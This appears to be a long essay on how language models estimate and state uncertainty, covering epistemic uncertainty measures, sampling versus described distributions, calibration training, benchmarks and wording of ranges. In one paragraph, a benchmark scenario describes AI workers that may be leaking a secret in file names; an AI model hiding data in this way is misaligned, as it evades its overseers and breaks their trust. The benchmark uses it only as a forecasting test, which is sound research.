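Researchers usually test these methods on questions with one correct answer, where any spread in the answers must come from ignorance. But even a perfect forecaster should give a range when predicting a correlation (r) in a table. In November 2025, Tomov and colleagues examined how the methods perform when the correct answer is a distribution.

They define epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities p and the true probabilities p*, as Bakman and colleagues do. They then prove that no formula based on p alone can recover it. For any p, p* might equal p, which makes the epistemic uncertainty zero. Or p* might give probability 1 to the option with the lowest probability under p, which makes the epistemic uncertainty at least ln K, where K is the number of options. A formula based only on p gives the same value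 in both cases.

The proof applies directly to repeated sampling, since asking the same question repeatedly can reveal at most p. It doesn't rule out methods that use additional information, such as forecasts under several clarifications. Tomov and colleagues explicitly exclude ambiguity that a clarification could resolve.

They needed questions with known answer distributions for their experiments. For questions such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted how often each valid answer appeared with the question's subject in Wikipedia. The counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so they took the "true" probabilities to be 35%, 36% and 29%. This produced 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA. They compared these with TriviaQA, where each question has one correct answer.

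The table shows how often each method correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty, where guessing would score 0.50. The ranges cover six versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Method | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA (several) | AmbigQA (several) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of repeated answers | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
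| Non-linear probes | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information across three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

All the methods did much worse when several answers were valid. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores were reversed, with a wider spread of answers going with a better forecast. The problem was worse in larger models. On MAQA, the entropy of repeated answers scored 0.69 for a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters but 0.52 for one with 27 billion. The small model's answers often varied because it lacked the knowledge to answer, but more of the variation in the large model's answers came from questions with several right answers.

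The test makes the results look somewhat worse than they are, for two reasons. It takes the true distribution from counts in Wikipedia, which measure how often people mention an answer, not whether a model knows it. It also treats a failure to vary answers as a lack of knowledge. For example, a model that always says Elsa when asked to name one princess in *Frozen* is always right. But the true distribution by these counts is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna, so the method's formula gives that model an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.9 nats. Models trained to follow instructions often behave this way. This can't fully explain the poor results, because the versions without instruction training also scored only 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA with the entropy method.

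The definition also measures how wrong a forecast is, rather than how unsure the forecaster should be. A model whose prior for ρ is centred on 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.10, is still uncertain even if ρ turns out to be exactly 0.65. Over many questions, though, a good measure of uncertainty should be higher where the errors are larger, and a score of 0.51 means that the disagreement between the three models was almost unrelated to the size of the errors.

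### Models that describe but don't sample

Reading uncertainty from repeated answers also requires the answers to follow the distribution the model could describe. The answers didn't do so in the 70/30 test by Jang and colleagues. Their July 2026 paper reports a similar gap with real survey questions. For each pairing of an invented person and a question, GPT-4o answered 50 times in that person's role. In 57% of the pairings, it gave the same answer every time.

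On 100 opinion questions, the distribution built from the answers of invented people had 46% of its probability on the wrong options. When the model was instead asked once for the percentages of the whole population, the figure was 22%. Asking for the percentages was still more accurate on the 25 questions where this method did worst.

Instruction training seems to cause much of the gap. OLMo-2's developers released a version from every stage of its training, so Jang and colleagues could track the change. Before instruction training, the model put an average of 24% of its probability in the wrong place. That share rose at each of three later stages, reaching 44% after the last.

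Newer models differ in how much their answers vary. Asked to pick a random whole number from 1 to 100, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 in all 200 calls. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most frequent choice, 73, made up 11% of the answers. If spread measured ignorance, Claude would know far more than GPT-5.4 about the number, even though nobody could know a random number in advance.

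The spread also depends on how the prompt is written, so some of the spread that a model "should" have can be missing. Reordering the answer options and rephrasing the question between calls made the answers much more varied and reduced the error against the real surveys by 21%. Changes to spaces and punctuation had almost no effect.

This is a reason to request all the completions for the Rubin procedure in one call. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for lists of draws from four simple distributions. With one item per list, 30% to 60% of the probability was in the wrong place. With ten items, 5% or less was. The items came in nearly the same order in every list, so they weren't independent draws. The model was spreading them across the distribution, which is what the procedure needs. But the prompts stated or implied the target distribution, and a model may be worse at spreading completions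 across the regions a table could have come from.

### Training a model to sample

Sampling does improve with training. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (May 2026), Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The training prompts asked for one random number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean and standard deviation. In one version, the models learned from the exact probability of each possible next token, and in another, from many numbers drawn at random from the target distribution.

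Both versions worked about equally well. On 12 types of distribution that hadn't appeared in training, the typical distance between the models' numbers and the target fell by a factor of two to four. The models also gave more varied answers to ordinary requests, such as naming a random city. With the exact-probability version, the share of distinct answers in 100 tries rose from 6% to 40% for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

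The training that produced this improvement often weakened other abilities. Arithmetic declined most consistently, and general test scores fell for most of the smaller models, though some larger models, including Qwen3-14B, improved overall. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have made the models reason less.

This training makes a model better at following a distribution it has been given, but doesn't teach it anything about rainfall. Baldelli and colleagues distinguish the training from calibrating epistemic uncertainty. If the model's prior for ρ is too narrow, the trained model will reproduce that narrow prior more accurately. The training could still help methods that ask for random completions, because the between-variance is useless if the model always picks the same region.

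### Checking against exact probabilities

A split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is hard to test on real questions because nobody knows the true amount of each. A table has one observed r, and a company either defaults on its debts or doesn't. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) solves this for yes-or-no outcomes by drawing its questions from invented worlds.

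The three worlds cover peer review of scientific papers, companies that may default, and AI workers that may be leaking a secret in file names. In each one, a complete set of facts determines the outcome, but the model reads a memo that contains only some of them. Many complete sets of facts fit the same memo, and the exact probability of the outcome is the average over all of those sets. Dai and colleagues can make a world harder to predict by leaving more facts out of the memos.

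A model's expected loss on each case is the entropy of the exact probability p* plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p* to the model's answer q. For one company in the benchmark, p* is 12.3%. If a model answered 25%, its expected loss would be 0.42 nats, of which 0.37 is unavoidable for anyone who has read only the memo and 0.05 comes from the model's error. Without p*, these two parts could not be calculated from whether the company defaulted.

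Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 example memos for each case, because a model can't learn the rules of an invented world any other way. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the exact probabilities for peer review, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 came closest for credit risk and leaked secrets. More examples improved the forecasts of Jev, a model built for making decisions, for peer review and credit risk, but made little difference for leaked secrets.

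The 0.37 nats is "irreducible" only while the memo stays the same, because it comes entirely from metadata that Dai and colleagues left out. This makes the benchmark suitable for testing a method like Hou and colleagues'. A researcher could remove one fact from a memo, have a model suggest possible values for it, and compare the disagreement between the resulting forecasts with the exact mutual information. If the model overlooked plausible values, the disagreement would usually be too small.

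The same design would work for correlations. Researchers could invent populations with a known ρ, draw tables of 20, 100 or 10,000 rows from them, and vary how much of the description each prompt includes. For every prompt, they would then know exactly how much variance comes from sampling and how much from missing metadata. This would test whether a method can separate the two, but not how much a model has learned about real weather.

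## How should a model state each uncertainty?

A model may answer "50%, plus or minus 20" even when almost all of its uncertainty about a statistic comes from not being told the country. The reader can't tell whether the 20 reflects doubt about which population is meant, sampling error in the survey or variation among the people surveyed, so they don't know whether a bigger sample or a better description would help. Error bars in scientific articles can be ambiguous in the same way. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of 2012 articles in *Nature Methods*, in which 49% of the error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and 5% were unexplained.

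### An answer for each target

| What the user wants to know | Form of answer | What to state with it |
|---|---|---|
| The figure for a whole population | A credible interval | Which population and year, and how the variable is defined |
| The figure in one table or survey | A predictive interval | The same, plus the assumed sample size and how the sample was chosen |
| The value for one individual | A distribution of values, such as a median and a few percentiles | Which group the individual comes from |

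If the user hasn't given a sample size, the model should assume one and state it, so that the reader can adjust the range for the actual size. Renda and colleagues told their models which target they meant, and a model should likewise tell the reader which target its answer refers to.

Percentiles describe individual values better than a "plus or minus" does, because wages and rainfall tend to have a long tail on one side. In the precipitation example, which assumes a bell curve, the model could state that half of all stations get between 595 and 1,005 mm a year, and that one in ten gets less than 300 or more than 1,300 mm.

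Sometimes one number is enough. If the model's best guess is that 50% of people would say yes to a question, then the chance that one randomly chosen person says yes is 50%, however unsure the model is of the true share. Adding "give or take 20 points" would describe the model's uncertainty about the share, but it wouldn't change the prediction for that person. One number is also enough when the user would make the same decision for every value in the range.

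A model can give one range for both the population parameter and the sample statistic when the standard error (SE) is small compared with τ, the standard deviation of the model's distribution for the parameter. The predictive interval for the statistic is wider than the credible interval for the parameter by a factor of √(1 + SE²/τ²). If SE is a third of τ, the difference is only about 5%.

### A survey of 400 people

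Suppose 400 people answered a survey question about whether their household has a pet, and the user wants the model to predict the share who said yes. The model's best guess is 50%. The standard error for 400 people is √(0.5 × 0.5/400), or 2.5 percentage points. The table gives 95% ranges for a model that has little information about the population and for one with good metadata.

| | SD for the true share is 10 points | SD for the true share is 2 points |
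|---|---|---|
| True share in the population | 30–70% | 46–54% |
| Share among the 400 people | 30–70% | 44–56% |
| One person picked at random | 50% chance of a yes | 50% chance of a yes |

If the standard deviation for the population is 10 points, the combined standard deviation for the survey is √(10² + 2.5²), or 10.3 points, so the two ranges are the same after rounding. If it is 2 points, the combined standard deviation is √(2² + 2.5²), or 3.2 points, so the range for the survey is clearly wider.

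In the first case, the prompt contains only the question and the number of respondents. A bad answer would be:

> About 50%, with a margin of error of 5 points.

Five points is the usual margin for a survey of 400, so the answer looks professional. But it would be right only if the model knew that the true share was 50%. With a standard deviation of 10.3 points, the survey's result would fall within 5 points of 50% only about 37% of the time. A better answer would be:

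> My best guess is 50%, but I don't know which country this is, and pet ownership varies a lot between countries. The true share could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and a survey of 400 people would give a result in about the same range. Which country was it?

The model should ask about the country first only if knowing it would narrow the range most. Suppose the variance is 100 (a standard deviation of 10 points), with 81 from the country, 9 from the year, 6 from the exact wording (such as whether fish count) and 4 from things that no description would settle. If these sources are independent and the best guess stays at 50%, learning the country narrows the range for the true share from 30–70% to 41–59%. Learning only the year or only the wording narrows it to 31–69%.

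In the second case, the user has supplied all three facts. A bad answer would be:

> Between 46% and 54%.

This is a correct range for the population, but the user asked about the survey, whose result would fall inside it only about 78% of the time. A better answer would be:

> My estimate is about 50%. I'd put the true share for the country between 46% and 54%. A random sample of 400 people will miss the true share by a few points by chance, so I expect a result between 44% and 56%. More background wouldn't narrow that range much.

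If the model learned the true share exactly, the range for the survey would shrink only to 45–55%. Knowing how the first 200 people answered would help more, because their answers are part of the result, and would cut the range from about ±6 points to about ±4. A user who is still planning the survey could also get a range of 45–55% by interviewing 1,600 people instead.

### When to ask a question

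Answering a clarifying question takes the user time, so the model should ask one only if the reply would probably narrow the range enough to matter. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe a method by Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) that picks the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. They also criticise an earlier method by Zhang and Choi (2023), which was meant to spare users tedious questions, because it measured total uncertainty when it was supposed to estimate how much a clarification would improve the model's answer.

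In the pet survey, a 50% forecast for one person has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no forecast. Learning the country would remove only about 0.02 bits of that on average. A model that asked questions whenever its total uncertainty was high would ask about the country, even though the answer would hardly help.

The user may not know the answer either, so the model should give its wide range first and ask afterwards, as in the better answer above. If the user can't say which country it was, the model can give a separate estimate for each likely country and combine them with Rubin's rules.

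### "70% sure" and "a 70% chance"

English already offers two ways to state a probability, and people use them differently. For *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (2016), Ülkümen, Fox and Malle collected 965 expressions of uncertainty from *New York Times* articles published in 2008 and 2009. Of these, 361 used "sure", "confident" or "certain", and 604 used words like "chance", "likely" or "probability".

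The "chance" words were more common when chance was more relevant. They appeared in 94% of statements based on calculation or logic, 79% of those based on trends or facts, and 51% of those based on intuition or no stated source. They also appeared in 71% of statements about the future but only 45% of those about the past, where somebody could look up the answer.

Listeners notice the difference between the two wordings. In another of the studies, 128 students read pairs of statements such as "I am 70% sure I'll win the poker tournament" and "I think there is a 70% chance I'll win the poker tournament", and decided which speaker was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players. The 105 students in the main analysis matched an average of 7.78 of 10 such reasons to the wording the researchers had predicted, compared with 5 for guessing.

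The wording of a question can also change what people pay attention to. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 299 students to judge whether a friend called Tom had worn a cap the day before. The students had one clue from memory (either a vague sense or a clearer impression of having seen the cap in a lecture) and one about habit (Tom wears a cap either a few times a week or almost every day). About half of them completed the sentence "I am __% sure", and the rest completed "I'd say there is a __% chance".

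The average answers didn't differ reliably between the two wordings. But the memory clue had more influence on the students who said how sure they were, and the habit clue on those who gave a chance. The experiments tested only people, but if language models respond in the same way, a model's answer to "how sure are you?" might reflect more of its information about a population, and its answer to "what is the chance?" might reflect more about how samples vary.

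For the survey, this suggests saying "I'm 95% sure that the true share is between 46% and 54%" but "there's a 95% chance that a sample of 400 gives between 44% and 56%". I wouldn't rely on this wording alone, because "sure" also suggests a stronger belief. When 154 students chose the more natural phrase for various events, they gave an average probability of 75% to events they described with "sure" and 53% to those they described with "chance". Their use of "sure" rose by only about 3 percentage points for each extra point on a seven-point scale of how knowable an event was. Adding the reason, such as "because I don't know the country", makes the kind of uncertainty much clearer.

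Ülkümen and colleagues also point out that we can treat our own knowledge as a matter of chance. "I am 90% sure that the capital of Turkey is Ankara" is about one fact, while "There is a 90% chance that I answered correctly" can mean that nine in ten answers given with this much confidence are right. The second statement is about coverage, so a developer that had measured a model's coverage could include it in the model's answers. For the model with the best coverage in the Zagreb study, answers could include a note that its 95% ranges contain the true figure about 44% of the time.

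### Precise averages and unpredictable individuals

Readers who see a narrow range for an average easily conclude that individuals are alike. Hofman and colleagues tested this with an imaginary game in which the player who slides a boulder farthest wins 250 "Ice Dollars". A standard boulder slides 100 metres on average and a special one slides 104 metres. Individual slides have a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder beats the standard one only 57% of the time.

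The researchers recruited 2,400 people online and analysed the answers of 1,743, after removing people who had taken part in a pilot or failed an attention check. Some saw a chart of the two averages with 95% confidence intervals, which extended only about 1 metre to either side because they were calculated from 1,000 slides. Others saw the same averages with bars that covered 95% of single slides, 30 metres to either side. The researchers call these bars prediction intervals, but the bars describe single slides, not the average of a new sample.

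| | Saw confidence intervals | Saw ranges for single slides | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning with the special boulder | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Price they would pay to rent it, in Ice Dollars | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

(The last figure is for a player who only wants to maximise expected winnings.)

Both groups overestimated the special boulder, but the confidence intervals made it look almost unbeatable. Captions that described both kinds of range reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. With these captions, the prices were 72 and 54, and the gap between the groups' estimates of the chance of winning fell from 1.29 standard deviations to 0.40.

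In a second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, participants also built the distribution of slides they expected by placing 100 balls on a scale. Their averages were about right whichever chart they had seen, but the standard deviation was about 11 metres among those who had seen confidence intervals and about 17.5 metres, closer to the true 15.3, among those who had seen ranges for single slides. Confidence intervals also made people less sensitive to the size of the effect. When the researchers raised the true chance of winning to 76%, the average estimate rose by only 3 points in that group, compared with 10 among those who saw ranges for single slides.

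All of these questions were about the results of single slides, so they favoured the charts that showed single slides. People who saw only the wide bars might have done worse if asked whether the averages really differ. Hofman and colleagues leave that to future research.

Training doesn't seem to stop people from confusing the precision of an estimate with the predictability of individual outcomes. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, published in 2023, Zhang, Heck and colleagues report three randomised experiments in which participants saw the same scientific findings presented in different ways. They conclude that even experts make this mistake.

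This is a reason for a model to mention individual cases even when the user asked about an average. In the precipitation example, "The national average is between 702 and 898 mm" is a correct credible interval, but a farmer might read it as a forecast for one valley. The model could add that about three in four stations fall outside that range.

### "Likely" is not a range

Models can also express uncertainty in words such as "likely" or "probably", and most seem to interpret these words much as people do. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people and ten models to assign probabilities to 14 such expressions. In a typical item, a speaker believes it is likely that her boss has two pets. Seven of the models gave probabilities similar to people's. However, the models' answers were influenced more than people's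 by their own beliefs about whether a statement was true.

Models don't necessarily use probability phrases the way they interpret them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, listed the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases, based on an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then worked out which probability for each phrase would best predict whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were right.

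| Phrase | What people take it to mean | Best fit to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

A reader who took GPT-4o's "very likely" at face value would trust it far too much on these questions. But the exact figures are doubtful. A value of 0% for "likely" is hard to believe, and several other phrases have identical values, so each value probably comes from only a few answers. GPT-4o is also an old model.

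*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. A model might use uncertainty phrases in its own way but consistently, so the study calculated each model's average confidence in the sentences containing each phrase. It measured confidence by asking the same question again and counting how often the new answers contradicted the sentence, with fewer contradictions meaning higher confidence.

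GPT-5 used phrases fairly consistently within one kind of task, where the average confidence for a phrase differed from the confidence in a new sentence by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different task, the difference was 0.26. Average confidence also varied little between phrases. Within a dataset, its standard deviation across phrases was about 16% of the mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

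Most models seemed to rank the phrases in a similar order from one task to the next, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader of these two models' output learns more from whether a sentence contains a hedge than from which hedge it uses.

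Even if a model used phrases for uncertainty with perfect consistency, they would reflect only how much its repeated answers vary, which is a poor measure of what it knows about a population. Phrases are also too vague for a predicted statistic, since "likely around 50%" could mean 30–70% or 46–54%. A model can use words to explain where the uncertainty comes from, but it should give the range in numbers.

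### What OpenAI asks of its models

In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. This value rules out the false 5-point margin in the first survey answer. It helps less with the second bad answer, because "between 46% and 54%" is a truthful statement about the population.

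The revision also removed much of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly cover. Choosing between a credible and a predictive interval is one such situation. Worked examples could help, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A survey question with two plausible ranges would be a harder example.

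### Ignorance that doesn't fit in an interval

Some people doubt that ranges like these are worth giving. In *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, a post for a graduate seminar on forecasting, Recht (2026) responds to a paper by Charles Manski, who criticises governments for publishing forecasts without stating any uncertainty. Manski suggests, for example, that the US Congressional Budget Office could have reported the 10th and 90th percentiles of the outcomes it considered for a 2017 health care bill.

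Recht objects that the probability attached to an interval depends on a series of modelling decisions that nobody can verify, and that there is no second interval to express doubts about those decisions. Forecasters can also use a range to avoid ever being wrong. It's often unclear how to act on a range. For example, a government may not know what to do differently if economic growth has a 95% chance of being between 0% and 7%. Recht thinks only a couple of the many sources of uncertainty that Manski lists can be quantified, and that people would rather know what to do if the forecast's story turns out to be wrong.

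The same objection applies to the pet survey. The range of 44–56% assumes that the 400 people were a random sample. If a pet food company recruited them from its customers, the result could be 95%. The model could allow for this by widening the range to 40–95%, but that range would describe both possibilities badly.

The complaint that a range can't be wrong applies only to a single range. If a thousand 95% ranges contain the true value only 440 times, they are too narrow. Hobor and colleagues showed that models are overconfident by measuring this coverage, which they couldn't have done if the models had only described their doubts in prose. Recht remarks that a good engineer just doubles the error bars, but we need to score the intervals to find out whether that is enough. If errors follow a bell curve, doubling would raise coverage of 44% to about 76% and coverage of 9% to only about 18%,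 both still short of 95%.

Ranges can also guide decisions if they separate the two uncertainties. A user who sees 30–70% for both the population and the survey should find out the country first, because interviewing more people before then would waste money if the goal is to predict the result. If the ranges are 46–54% for the population and 44–56% for the survey, a more detailed description would add little.

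None of this helps with the pet food company. For that kind of ignorance, Recht is right that the model has to say something that isn't an interval. It could name the assumption that would do the most damage if it were false, and what to do in that case:

> This range assumes that the 400 people were chosen at random from the whole country. If the result is far outside 44–56%, it's worth checking how the survey found them before concluding that the country is unusual.
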